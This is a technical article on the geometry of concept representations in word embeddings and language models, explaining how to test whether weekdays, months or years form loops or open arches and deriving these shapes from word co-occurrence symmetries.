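Many published estimates of dimension describe all the activations in a layer instead of those for one concept. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports that the estimated dimension peaks in the middle layers of six models. These estimates reflect variation in everything the activations represent, so we can't use them to determine how many coordinates weekdays or years need.

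Estimates of intrinsic dimension may not measure it. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show that a layer can't increase intrinsic dimension if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, which is true of nearly all layers. Yet when they ran 10,000 prompts each through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the estimates rose in the early layers. Strictly speaking, the true dimension is always zero, because finite sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary produce separate points. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely followed the entropy of the variances, which measures how evenly variance is distributed over linear directions.

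The proof concerns dimension at infinitely small distances, whereas every estimate depends on the distances between actual neighbours. A layer could stretch a variation that was too small to notice until it is as large as those distances, and the estimate would rise without contradicting the proof. The estimates still describe geometry at a particular scale, but they don't give the number of coordinates that the layer uses.

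### Why seven centroids are not enough

Averaging removes much of the noise but leaves too few points for a local estimate of dimension. Levina and Bickel's recommended range starts at ten neighbours, but each weekday centroid has only six.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator needs only two neighbours per point, but it assumes random sampling. If the seven centroids are equally spaced on a circle, each has two nearest neighbours at the same distance. Every ratio μ of the second distance to the first is then 1, every logarithm is 0, and the estimated dimension is infinite. The estimate is still too high if the spacing is slightly uneven. On a flat circle with the gaps of 44.3° to 59.8° that Gupta and colleagues measured, no ratio can exceed 1.32, so the estimate can't be lower than 3.6, although the true dimension is 1.

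More values help only if the estimator also uses more neighbours. For evenly spaced points on a long straight line, the Levina–Bickel estimate is 1.4 with ten neighbours and 1.2 with twenty. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate is infinite however many points there are.

Linear measures of dimension still work with seven centroids, though they can't exceed 6. Seven centroids equally spaced on a flat circle have a participation ratio of 2, while seven of equal length in mutually perpendicular directions have a ratio of 6. A ratio near 2 is therefore evidence that the centroids lie close to a plane, but not that they form a loop, because seven points scattered over a plane can also have a ratio of 2.

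### The horseshoe effect

Ordered data often forms an arch in the leading components, which is easy to mistake for part of a circle. Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analysed it using votes in the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance between each pair of 401 members by how often the two voted differently, then mapped the distances with multidimensional scaling. The map had two horseshoes, one for each party, although political position within a party does not wrap around.

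The explanation is that only short distances are informative. Suppose members are equally spaced along a line from 0 to 1, and the dissimilarity between two members a distance d apart is

1 − e^(−d).

The dissimilarity is close to d for near neighbours but levels off for distant ones. It is 0.39 for two members half the line apart and 0.63 for the two at the ends. On a straight line, the ends would have to be at least twice as dissimilar as the first pair, so a map that preserves these dissimilarities has to bend.

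With u as a member's position measured from the middle of the line, Diaconis and colleagues found that the two leading components are approximately

sin(3.67u) and cos(6.39u).

Here u runs from −½ to ½. The sine rises along almost the whole order, while the cosine rises to the middle and then falls. Plotting one against the other gives an arch.

PCA gives the same picture when the similarity between activations levels off in this way. PCA only rotates and projects, so it can't bend a straight line. An arch therefore means that the activations lie on a curve, but the bend alone is no evidence that the concept is cyclic. GPT-2's activations for years, which looked circular in two dimensions, lie on an open curve of this kind.

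An arch can be hard to tell from a closed loop when there are few values. Seven equally spaced values on the arch of Diaconis and colleagues cover about 240° around the origin, and sorting them by angle gives the right order. A periodic spline would join the two ends without any sign of a problem.

### Testing whether the curve closes

The easiest way to check whether a manifold is closed is to compare the distance between its two ends with the steps between neighboring values. On an evenly spaced loop, the step from the last value back to the first is as long as the others, whereas on the seven-value arch it is more than three times the average step. The weekdays pass this check in Gupta and colleagues' data, where the gaps between consecutive days, including Sunday to Monday, range from 44.3° to 59.8°. The distance should be measured in the full activation space, because a projection can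 bring distant ends together. Even there, a small gap isn't conclusive. In the car model of Wurgaft and colleagues, the two ends of the valley produced similar activations even though the road between them doesn't form a loop.

A researcher can also leave one value out of the data, fit an open curve and a closed one to the rest, and compare how well each predicts the missing value. The most informative values to leave out are those next to the possible join. If the researcher removes Sunday from the ideal weekday circle, a periodic spline misses it by 0.05, the same error as for Wednesday. A natural spline misses it by 0.64 because it extends beyond Saturday in a straight line. On an arch, the closed curve should do worse because it pulls the missing end towards the opposite one.

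Comparing how well fixed shapes fit is less decisive. For dates in Llama 3.1 8B, Tiblias and colleagues found that a circle fit only slightly better than a semicircle. Their score covers all pairs of dates, but the distance between two dates differs sharply between the shapes only when the dates fall on opposite sides of New Year. A researcher could score those pairs separately to better tell the shapes apart.

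Persistent homology tests for a loop without fitting a curve. For a given distance ε, it links every two points that are at most ε apart and fills in the triangle between any three points that are all linked to each other. When ε is tiny, every point is separate. As ε grows, the points join into larger pieces, and the links may form a ring with an unfilled hole. Eventually triangles cover the hole. The method records the values of ε at which each hole appears and disappears. Noise tends to produce holes that appear at one ε and disappear at a slightly larger ε, so a hole that lasts over a wide range of ε is evidence of a loop.

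For seven equally spaced days on a circle of radius 1, the process goes like this:

| Value of ε | New links | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | Days one apart | The ring closes and a hole appears |
| 1.56 | Days two apart | Triangles fill in along the rim, but none covers the centre |
| 1.95 | Days three apart | Triangles cover the centre and the hole disappears |

The arch has no hole at any ε, because links across it fill in the inside before a link joins its ends. Seven unrelated directions of equal length don't produce a hole either, since they are all the same distance apart and every link appears at once. The test can distinguish a loop from an arch or a set of unrelated directions, even with seven points.

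The hole becomes less clear when each centroid also has a component of its own. If every day had an extra perpendicular component as long as the ring's radius, the hole would appear at ε = 1.66 and disappear at ε = 2.41, a ratio of 1.45, compared with 2.25 for the flat ring. The method also ignores labels, so seven days in scrambled order around a circle would give the same result as in calendar order.

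Researchers have used such tools mainly on larger clouds of activations. In *Hidden Holes*, Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2026) applied a measure they call perforation, based on the same branch of topology, to representations of natural sentences. They found more topological complexity in gated recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time, than in GPT-style transformers. A hole in such a cloud isn't tied to a particular concept, so it can't show that weekdays or months form a loop.

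### How much the right order proves

Gupta and colleagues used a check that again requires labels. They found the shortest closed tour through the centroids. If this tour visits the days in calendar order, the arrangement matches the calendar. This evidence is stronger when more other orders were possible.

There are (n − 1)!/2 closed tours of n values. The starting point doesn't matter, so we can fix one value and arrange the others in (n − 1)! orders. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so we divide by 2. The seven weekdays have 720/2 = 360 tours, and the twelve months have 39,916,800/2 = 19,958,400.

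If a model placed its centroids at random, the weekdays would therefore pass with a probability of 1 in 360, or about 0.3%. A pass is fairly weak evidence when a researcher can choose among many layers, tokens and models. Among 32 independent random arrangements, the chance that at least one passes is about 8.5%. The layers of one model are not independent, so the chance that at least one passes by luck is between 0.3% and 8.5%. For months, the chance of at least one lucky pass in 32 independent attempts is less than 1 in 600,000.

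The overlapping starting months in Wurgaft and colleagues' month prompts could also put the centroids in calendar order, even if the model has no calendar representation. Counting the possible orders helps rule out chance, but not this explanation.

Recovering the correct closed tour doesn't show that the curve closes, because the shortest closed tour through the seven points on the arch also follows their true order and then jumps from the last point back to the first. For an open concept, a better test is to find the shortest path that visits every value without returning to its start. There are more possible paths of this kind than closed tours (n!/2, or 2,520 for seven values), so recovering the right one is stronger evidence of order.

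## Why do cyclic concepts form loops and ordered concepts form open curves?

The centroids of activations for the days of the week form a loop, while GPT-2's activations for the years of the twentieth century form a curve with two ends. One explanation comes from topology and another from the statistics of text. The topological explanation is shorter, but it assumes much of what needs to be explained.

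### What topology guarantees

Modell and colleagues assume that the map from concept values to points on the manifold is continuous and one-to-one, and that the set of values is compact. An interval of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints. By a standard theorem, the inverse map is then also continuous, which makes the map a homeomorphism. It must therefore send an interval to a curve with two ends and a circle to a loop.

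Compactness matters because without it an ordered concept could form a loop. For example, a map can wind the period from the start of 1900 up to, but not including, the start of 2000 once around a circle. Every moment gets its own point, and nearby moments get nearby points. But the last moments of 1999 land beside the first moment of 1900, so the inverse is not continuous. Including the start of 2000 makes the period compact and rules this map out, because the starts of 1900 and 2000 would fall on the same point and the map would no longer be one-to-one.

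The argument does not explain why training would produce a continuous map. A network could give the twelve months twelve unrelated directions and still tell them apart. Topology also doesn't determine the loop's shape, since a flat circle, a square and a knot are all homeomorphic. Modell and colleagues point out that a bent curve gives later layers more to compute with, which would make such a curve useful but doesn't explain how a model comes to have one.

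### Counting words that occur together

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives both shapes from how often words appear near each other. The proofs concern word embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than language models. A word embedding model gives each word one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence, and learns only from pairs of nearby words.

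Two words co-occur when they appear within a set distance of each other, here 16 words, with closer pairs counting for more. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let Pᵢ be the overall frequency of word i. If words were scattered at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalized co-occurrence matrix M* measures the departure from this:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

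An entry is 0 if two words co-occur as often as expected by chance, 1 if they co-occur three times as often as that, and −2 if they never do, and it can't exceed 2. When the ratio Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ is near 1, the entry is close to the ratio's logarithm, which linguists call pointwise mutual information. For example, a pair that co-occurs twice as often as expected by chance has an entry of 0.67, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.69.

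An earlier paper, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the training of a close approximation to word2vec exactly, using only the statistics of the text. In effect, training looks for vectors w whose dot products match M*, by minimising

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ − M*ᵢⱼ)².

The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector φ assigns a number to every word in such a way that multiplying by M* only rescales the whole list, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. An embedding with d dimensions uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and word i's coordinate along the n-th of them is

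√λₙ × φₙ(i).

Word embeddings therefore encode the leading eigenvectors of M*, and they spread out most along those with the largest eigenvalues.

To find the shape of the months, suppose for now that the embedding has enough dimensions to match M* exactly. The dot products between the month vectors then equal the entries in the 12 × 12 block of M* for the months. PCA centres the twelve vectors by subtracting their average from each, so it gives the eigenvectors of the centred block. The rest of the vocabulary does not affect the result.

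### Why a ring gives a circle

Karkada and colleagues assume that M* has translation symmetry, meaning that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them. January and March then have the same entry as June and August:

M*ᵢⱼ = C(distance from i to j).

They call the function C the co-occurrence kernel. Because the year wraps around, each row of the block is the row above it shifted one place to the right, and the entry pushed off the end reappears at the start. This makes the block a circulant matrix, whose eigenvectors are always waves.

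To see this, give item j on a ring of n items the value cos(jα). The angle α must be a whole number of turns divided by n, so that the wave meets itself after one lap. Multiplying by the matrix replaces the value at item j with the sum of C(a) cos((j + a)α) over all steps a around the ring. The addition formula for cosines turns this into

cos(jα) × Σ C(a) cos(aα) − sin(jα) × Σ C(a) sin(aα).

The second sum is zero, because a step forwards and an equal step backwards have the same similarity but opposite sines. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

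λ = Σ C(a) cos(aα).

The same calculation for sin(jα) gives the same λ, so the eigenvectors come in pairs, a cosine and a sine with equal eigenvalues. The embeddings extend equally far along both eigenvectors, so item j lies at a fixed multiple of (cos jα, sin jα). When α is 360°/n, the items lie in order around a circle.

The kernel determines which pair has the largest eigenvalue. A slow wave takes similar values at nearby items, so its eigenvalue is large when nearby items are most similar. For a kernel that falls off exponentially with distance, the slowest wave always comes first, and the leading plane shows each item once, in calendar order.

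By this derivation, translation symmetry alone would make the months circular even in a word embedding model, which never computes what month comes five months after November. Finding such a loop in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with it.

### Higher harmonics are ripples

Karkada and colleagues give exact sizes for an exponential kernel. They place the items on a ring of length 2, with positions x running from −1 to 1, and let similarity fall off as e^(−Δx/σ). The parameter σ sets how far the similarity reaches. They then add up the contributions from every lap, because text that mentions April and January may mean the January just past, the next one, or one further away. With many items, the amplitude of the n-th pair, which sets the radius of its circle, is

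aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

The pair with n = 1 completes one cycle per lap, the pair with n = 2 completes two, and so on. The pairs above n = 1 are the higher harmonics, and their amplitudes shrink as n grows but never reach zero. For σ = 0.5, which is a quarter of the ring or three months of the year, the circles for n = 2 and n = 3 have radii 0.56 and 0.39 times that of the circle for n = 1. Increasing σ lowers these ratios towards 1/2 and 1/3. As σ shrinks towards zero, all the radii become equal, because each item is then similar only to itself and has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

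Under these statistics, a loop is never a flat circle. With σ = 0.5, the leading plane contains only 54% of the loop's variance, and the ripples contain the rest. The loop used earlier to compare measures of dimension, (cos t, sin t, ½ cos 2t, ½ sin 2t), has the same proportions as the first two pairs when σ is large.

In three dimensions, the first two components draw the circle and the third rises and falls twice on the way round, which makes a saddle shape like the rim of a Pringles crisp. The loops that weaved up and down in Modell and colleagues' three-dimensional plot of the Mistral activations have this kind of shape. A plot of the first component against the third can be more confusing, because it may show a figure of eight (cos t against sin 2t) or an arch with two ends (cos t against cos 2t). The orientation PCA gives within each pair of components is arbitrary, so the same closed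 loop can produce either picture.

The harmonics also help explain why linear probes can recover a date or a year. A weighted sum of sine waves can approximate the position x, even though x jumps from 1 back to −1 where the ring closes. The first sine accounts for 61% of the variance of x, and the first five account for 89%. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for a one-dimensional concept, the unexplained share shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of components the probe uses. These statistics therefore predict that a probe will work well on a few components, even if the model has no separate direction for time.

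### What changes when the concept has two ends

For years, M* can have the same translation symmetry, but the rows no longer wrap around. The year 1900 has neighbours on only one side of the range, so the waves that close neatly on a ring are no longer eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues solve this case for many evenly spaced values between x = −1 and x = 1, again with similarity e^(−Δx/σ). Their Proposition 3 gives components that alternate between sines and cosines:

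sin(k₁x), cos(k₂x) − c₂, sin(k₃x), cos(k₄x) − c₄, …

The constants c make each cosine average to zero, and each component is scaled to a standard size. The frequencies k are the positive solutions of

- tan k = −σk for the sines, and
- tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines.

These conditions come from the ends of the range. Multiplying any pattern by an exponential kernel produces a pattern whose slope at the right-hand end is exactly −1/σ times its value there. The multiplication only rescales an eigenvector, so the eigenvector must also have this slope. For sin(kx), this means k cos k = −(1/σ) sin k, which rearranges to the first condition. The second condition is longer because centring also changes the cosines.

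On a ring, a wave only has to meet itself after one lap, and a cosine and a sine of the same frequency both do. On a line, the ends fix a different set of frequencies for each, so no two eigenvalues are equal. The amplitudes follow the same formula as before, with kₙ in place of πn. Squaring an amplitude gives the component's eigenvalue, shown here for σ = 1:

| Component | Wave on a ring | Eigenvalue | Wave on a line | Eigenvalue |
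|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cos(πx) | 0.18 | sin(2.03x) | 0.39 |
| 2 | sin(πx) | 0.18 | cos(3.29x) | 0.17 |
| 3 | cos(2πx) | 0.05 | sin(4.91x) | 0.08 |
| 4 | sin(2πx) | 0.05 | cos(6.36x) | 0.05 |

For values on a line, the first component puts them in order and the second bends them into an arch, as in the horseshoe effect. Later components add higher-frequency oscillations, as they do for values on a ring.

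The first component peaks before x = 1 because its frequency k₁ always lies between π/2 and π. With σ = 1, it peaks at x = 0.77 and has dropped by 10% at x = 1. Larger values of σ make this drop smaller. The second component still separates the values on either side of the peak, so every value has its own point and the arch does not cross itself.

Diaconis and colleagues found two waves behind their horseshoes, sin(3.67u) and cos(6.39u). These are the first two components for σ = 2, with u = x/2. In their voting data, the most extreme politicians were slightly closer to the centre than the tips of the horseshoe. On this account, the arch that can mislead someone reading a plot is the expected shape for any ordered concept whose values co-occur less often as they get further apart.

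### Four seasons and four sizes

The formulas above describe many closely spaced values, but four are enough to see the difference between a ring and a line. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0.2 with the one opposite. The matrix for winter, spring, summer and autumn is

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
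| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying the first row by it gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the second row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The full product is (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so the eigenvalue is 0.8. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn, also has an eigenvalue of 0.8. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2. The fourth eigenvector gives every season the same number, so centring removes it.

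Four shirt sizes, small, medium, large and extra large, lie on a line that does not wrap around, so small and extra large are three steps apart. In this example, the similarities are again 1, 0.5 and 0.2 at distances of 0, 1 and 2, and the similarity at a distance of 3 is 0.1. After centring, the eigenvalues are about 1.06, 0.60 and 0.34, and no two are equal.

Multiplying each eigenvector, scaled to length 1, by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates:

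| Item | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |
| Small | −0.64 | −0.39 | 0.19 |
| Medium | −0.34 | 0.39 | −0.36 |
| Large | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Extra large | 0.64 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

In the first two components, the seasons are at the corners of a square. The third raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, forming the earlier saddle with only four points. The sizes increase steadily along the first component, and the second puts the two middle sizes above the two extremes, forming an arch. With all three components, neighbouring seasons, including autumn and winter, are exactly 1 apart. Neighbouring sizes are also exactly 1 apart, while small and extra large are 1.34 apart.

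The two matrices differ only in the similarity between the first item and the last, which is 0.5 for the seasons and 0.1 for the sizes. If texts mentioned small and extra large together more often, the two largest eigenvalues would move towards each other and meet at 0.8, and the arch would close into a square. So months form an evenly spaced loop only if December and January co-occur about as often, relative to chance, as June and July.

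The diagonal entries matter less. Karkada and colleagues found that in Wikipedia, the entries for a month with itself did not fit the exponential kernel. But adding the same amount to every diagonal entry adds that amount to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The components therefore keep their order and wave shapes, although the leading plane accounts for a smaller share of the variance.

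### Where the symmetry could come from

Translation symmetry is so far only an assumption about text. Karkada and colleagues offer a reason for it, which is that many words depend on the time of year. "Ski" is more common in texts about winter, and "beach" in texts about summer. Suppose word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and that its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = Pᵢ × (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where the function g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently of each other once the time of year is fixed, then averaging over the year gives

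Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ × (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)).

K is the average over the year of the product of the two words' seasonal variations in frequency. It depends only on the difference between the times of year when the words are most frequent, so M* has translation symmetry.

For example, suppose that each word's frequency follows a cosine wave over the year, 80% above average at its peak and 80% below at its lowest. Then K is 0.32 times the cosine of the angle between the two words' peak times. Words that peak together co-occur 32% more often than chance, and words that peak half a year apart 32% less often. A cosine kernel has almost no higher harmonics, so these words would form a nearly flat circle. Words with shorter, sharper seasons would produce stronger ripples.

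The symmetry is exact only if all the words share the same function g. A word such as "Halloween", which is concentrated in a few days, has a different profile from "autumn", so real text can match the model only approximately. Experiments are needed to determine how closely it matches and whether the resulting shapes carry over to language models.

### Other symmetries and their shapes

Concept values can also be related in ways other than rings and lines. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) proves a general version of the result for rings. It defines a symmetry as any rearrangement of the words that leaves every entry of M* unchanged, such as moving every month forward by one. Applying one symmetry after another gives another symmetry, and every symmetry can be undone, so the symmetries form a mathematical group.

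The theorem applies when exactly one move takes any word to any other. For example, only a shift of four months takes March to July. The theorem describes the embeddings using representations of the group. A representation assigns a matrix to each move, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for making both moves in turn. A rotation by 30° can represent a shift of one month, because twelve of them make a full turn. Rotations by 60°, 90°, 120° and 150° also work, as does a change of sign. These representations are called irreducible because they can't be broken down into smaller ones.

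According to the theorem, the coordinates of the embeddings are entries of the irreducible matrices. For months, those entries are the sines and cosines that Karkada and colleagues found. The five rotations give two coordinates each and the change of sign gives one, for a total of eleven, the most that twelve centred points can need. The text determines the size of each shape that the symmetry allows.

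Music gives a case in which the slowest wave is not dominant. Storan and colleagues consider the 24 major and minor triads, or three-note chords. Transposition shifts every chord by the same number of semitones, and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. Inverting and then transposing gives a different result from transposing and then inverting. The main shapes that this group of moves allows are pairs of interleaved circles with the same radius, one for the twelve major chords and one for the twelve minor ones. Each semitone can correspond to a turn of 30°, 60°, 90°, 120° or 150°.

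In Bach's chorales, the largest circle is the one that turns a chord by 150° per semitone. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns a chord by 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns. This places chords a fifth apart next to each other and chords a semitone apart almost opposite each other, an arrangement musicians call the circle of fifths. The same symmetry also allows a circle in semitone order, but the circle of fifths is larger because of how often Bach's chords occur near one another.

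A second theorem covers stars. If the co-occurrence of two stars' names depends only on the angle between them in the sky, every rotation of the sky is a symmetry. Many rotations take one star to another, so the first theorem does not apply directly. For stars spread evenly over the sky, the components are spherical harmonics, which are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. They come in sets of three, five, seven and so on, with equal eigenvalues within each set. The first set is the x, y and z coordinates, which place the stars on a sphere. The later sets add ripples to the sphere, as higher harmonics do to a loop, so a surface with an intrinsic dimension of 2 can need many linear dimensions.

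Some symmetries produce a series of splits instead of loops or smooth surfaces. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies categories arranged in a tree, such as animals divided into birds and fish. It assumes that two words co-occur less often the further apart they are on the tree. Swapping two sister branches then leaves M* unchanged, and the leading components separate broad categories first, then finer ones.

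The similarity values from the seasons example illustrate this too. Suppose bird and fish have a similarity of 0.5, as do flower and tree, and every animal has a similarity of 0.2 with every plant. The centred eigenvalues are then 1.1, 0.5 and 0.5. The largest corresponds to the contrast between animals and plants, and the equal pair separates bird from fish and flower from tree. An equal pair is not enough to identify a circle, because two unrelated splits can also produce equal eigenvalues.

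Storan and colleagues point out that many families of words have no such symmetry at all, and for those the theory makes no prediction.

### Negative eigenvalues and missing dimensions

The proofs above simplify real word embeddings in two ways. First, they assume M* has no negative eigenvalues. A vector's dot product with itself can't be negative, so a model that uses one set of vectors can't reproduce a negative eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues found that about half of the eigenvalues of M* for Wikipedia text were negative.

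Models such as word2vec avoid the restriction by learning two vectors for each word, one for its use as the target word and one for its use as context. Under suitable starting conditions, the dot products within the first set match a version of M* with every negative eigenvalue made positive. The waves remain if this altered matrix also has translation symmetry, but their sizes depend on a different kernel from the one a researcher measures by counting months. Karkada and colleagues say this is why their predictions usually miss the overall scale of the embeddings, though the predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the components are about right.

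Second, the proofs assume that the embedding has enough dimensions to match M* completely. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, that can take up to 25,000 dimensions, far more than practical models have. A smaller embedding keeps only the largest eigenvalues of the whole matrix, so the shape the months form depends on other words, such as "ski" and "beach", as well as on the block for the months.

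## How well does that explanation hold in trained language models?

The derivation explains language models only if real text has the assumed symmetry and language models form the same shapes as word embeddings. Word embeddings can test only the symmetry, because researchers compute them from the co-occurrence matrix, which determines their shape. A language model's activations could have a different shape.

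### Predicted curves and measured ones

Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles. They fitted the kernel's reach, σ, to the counts for months and years and used their formulas to predict the curve each set of words should form. They plotted the word embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, next to the predictions. The Gemma prompts were short, such as "In the year 1776", and the activations came from the last token.

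In all the plots, the months form a loop and the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues call the agreement excellent but give no score for Gemma. The plots support the order of the values and the difference between a loop and an open curve, but they don't show how closely the ripples match.

The mismatches have identifiable causes. The years of the two world wars put kinks in the curve of the word embeddings because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components. Gemma had the same problem when the prompt was only the month's name, but the distortion faded from layer to layer when the prompt was "The month of the year is May". Unlike a word embedding, a language model can use the sentence to separate the two senses.

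Gemma also has its own distortion because it splits years into single digits. The years 1735, 1835 and 1935 produce similar activations although they are each a century apart.

Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence between the names of the 48 contiguous US states falls off exponentially with distance on the map. As predicted, the leading components of the word embeddings, of a text embedding model and of Gemma all varied slowly across the country. They had to skip Gemma's first component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

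### Removing the links between months

If the circle came only from months appearing near one another, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the matrix, although they describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. For every pair of months, they set the co-occurrence probability to the value expected by chance, which makes the entry in M* zero. This changed 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries and did not change how often months co-occur with other words.

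They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words. The months, again without "May", still formed a circle in calendar order. The dot products between the month vectors were also close to the entries that the researchers had erased.

Their explanation is that many other words vary with the season. For example, suppose each season has a typical word ("ski", "blossom", "beach" or "harvest"). The seasons have entries of zero with each other, and so do the typical words. Each season has an entry of 1 with its own word, 0.5 with the words of the neighbouring seasons and 0.2 with the word of the opposite season. The best-fitting embeddings, with one vector per word, then give each season a dot product of 0.5 with itself, 0.25 with its neighbours and 0.1 with its opposite. These are half the values in the earlier seasons example, so the seasons form the same square at a smaller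 scale. Winter and spring are close together because they occur with similar words.

With thousands of seasonal words, the seasonal pattern becomes very hard to disturb, because its eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of such words, while the edit affects only the twelve months. An embedding with limited dimensions keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, so it keeps the seasonal pattern and can't reproduce the erased entries exactly.

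Karkada and colleagues tested this account on much smaller matrices that contained only the months and a few helper words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers had picked the seasonal words with a score that uses the calendar order of the months, which makes this result less surprising. But words drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error as more were added, though more slowly.

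These results are all for word embeddings. Nobody retrained a language model on the altered text, so the experiment doesn't show that Gemma's circle would still appear after the same change.

### Circles from compression

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a circle of months in a network with a different goal. They turned stretches of Wikipedia text into lists of 10,000 ones and zeros, each recording whether a common word occurs in the stretch. An autoencoder had to compress each list x into m numbers and then recover it:

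x̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ).

The vector wᵢ has m numbers and represents word i, bᵢ is a constant learned for that word, and the sum runs over all the other words. That sum is the interference from superposition. The usual account treats this interference as noise that the ReLU and a negative bᵢ remove.

When words are correlated, interference can help. A text that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a positive dot product between their vectors pushes the estimate for "Christmas" in the right direction. For "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained the name. With m = 1,000, the month vectors formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with.

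The circle depends on the network having far fewer dimensions than features. In an artificial version with twelve features whose correlations formed a ring, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs. With twelve, it made them all perpendicular, which removed the ring structure. In the Wikipedia networks, the months also lost their structure as m grew, while the first ten Roman numerals kept theirs at larger values of m.

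Weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights, favours the arrangements that use correlations. Keeping every word apart requires vectors of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words, here 10,000. Projecting the words onto a shared subspace of m dimensions brings that total down to m. Prieto and colleagues found that clusters of related words weakened when they raised m from 200 to 800 and returned when they added weight decay.

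The autoencoder and the theory of Karkada and colleagues give different results when many dimensions are available. A word embedding has to match the co-occurrence matrix, so its circle remains however many dimensions it has. The autoencoder only has to recover which words were present, so it loses the circle once it has enough dimensions to do that without it. A language model has to predict nearby words, which is more like the embedding's task, but this is only an analogy.

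### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues measured the agreement. For the months of the year, they replaced each set of entries that should be equal under the symmetry with its average and derived the shape from the result. They then rotated that shape to align with the vectors from the unaveraged matrix and measured the cosine similarity between the two. They used the same method for the chords in Bach's chorales. For stars, they used the true positions in the sky as the comparison.

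| Items | Vectors | Average cosine with the prediction | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Word embeddings, Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| 24 chords | Embeddings, 371 Bach chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 24 chords | ChordBERT activations | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 39 sky objects | Word embeddings, four astronomy books | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 188 sky objects | Mistral Large 2 activations | 0.92 | 0.12 |

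The two highest scores are the least informative about neural networks because their embeddings come straight from the matrix. These scores measure how close the text is to perfect symmetry, and they are still evidence that assuming symmetry is reasonable. Averaging over the symmetry preserved 87% of the variance in the month entries and 82% in the chord entries. None of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords came near 82%.

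ChordBERT is a small transformer trained on chord sequences, and its activations show the circle of fifths too. But Storan and colleagues chose the layer where the pattern was strongest, and they estimated the kernel from the model's own activations instead of from its training data. The result shows that the activations have the symmetry, but not that the symmetry comes from the training data.

The star data are a stronger test because the prediction doesn't depend on the model. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had recorded activations for 188 stars and constellations in seven large language models, using prompts about which objects are close together in the sky. They found that the activations lie on a sphere. If the symmetry argument is right, the sphere should also have ripples, with the spherical harmonics appearing set by set in later principal components. Storan and colleagues found roughly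 this order in five of the seven models, where the angle between two objects in the sky accounted for 40–58% of the variance in how similar their activations were. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline at 24%. In GPT-OSS-120B, the angle accounted for only 7%, and the order was scrambled.

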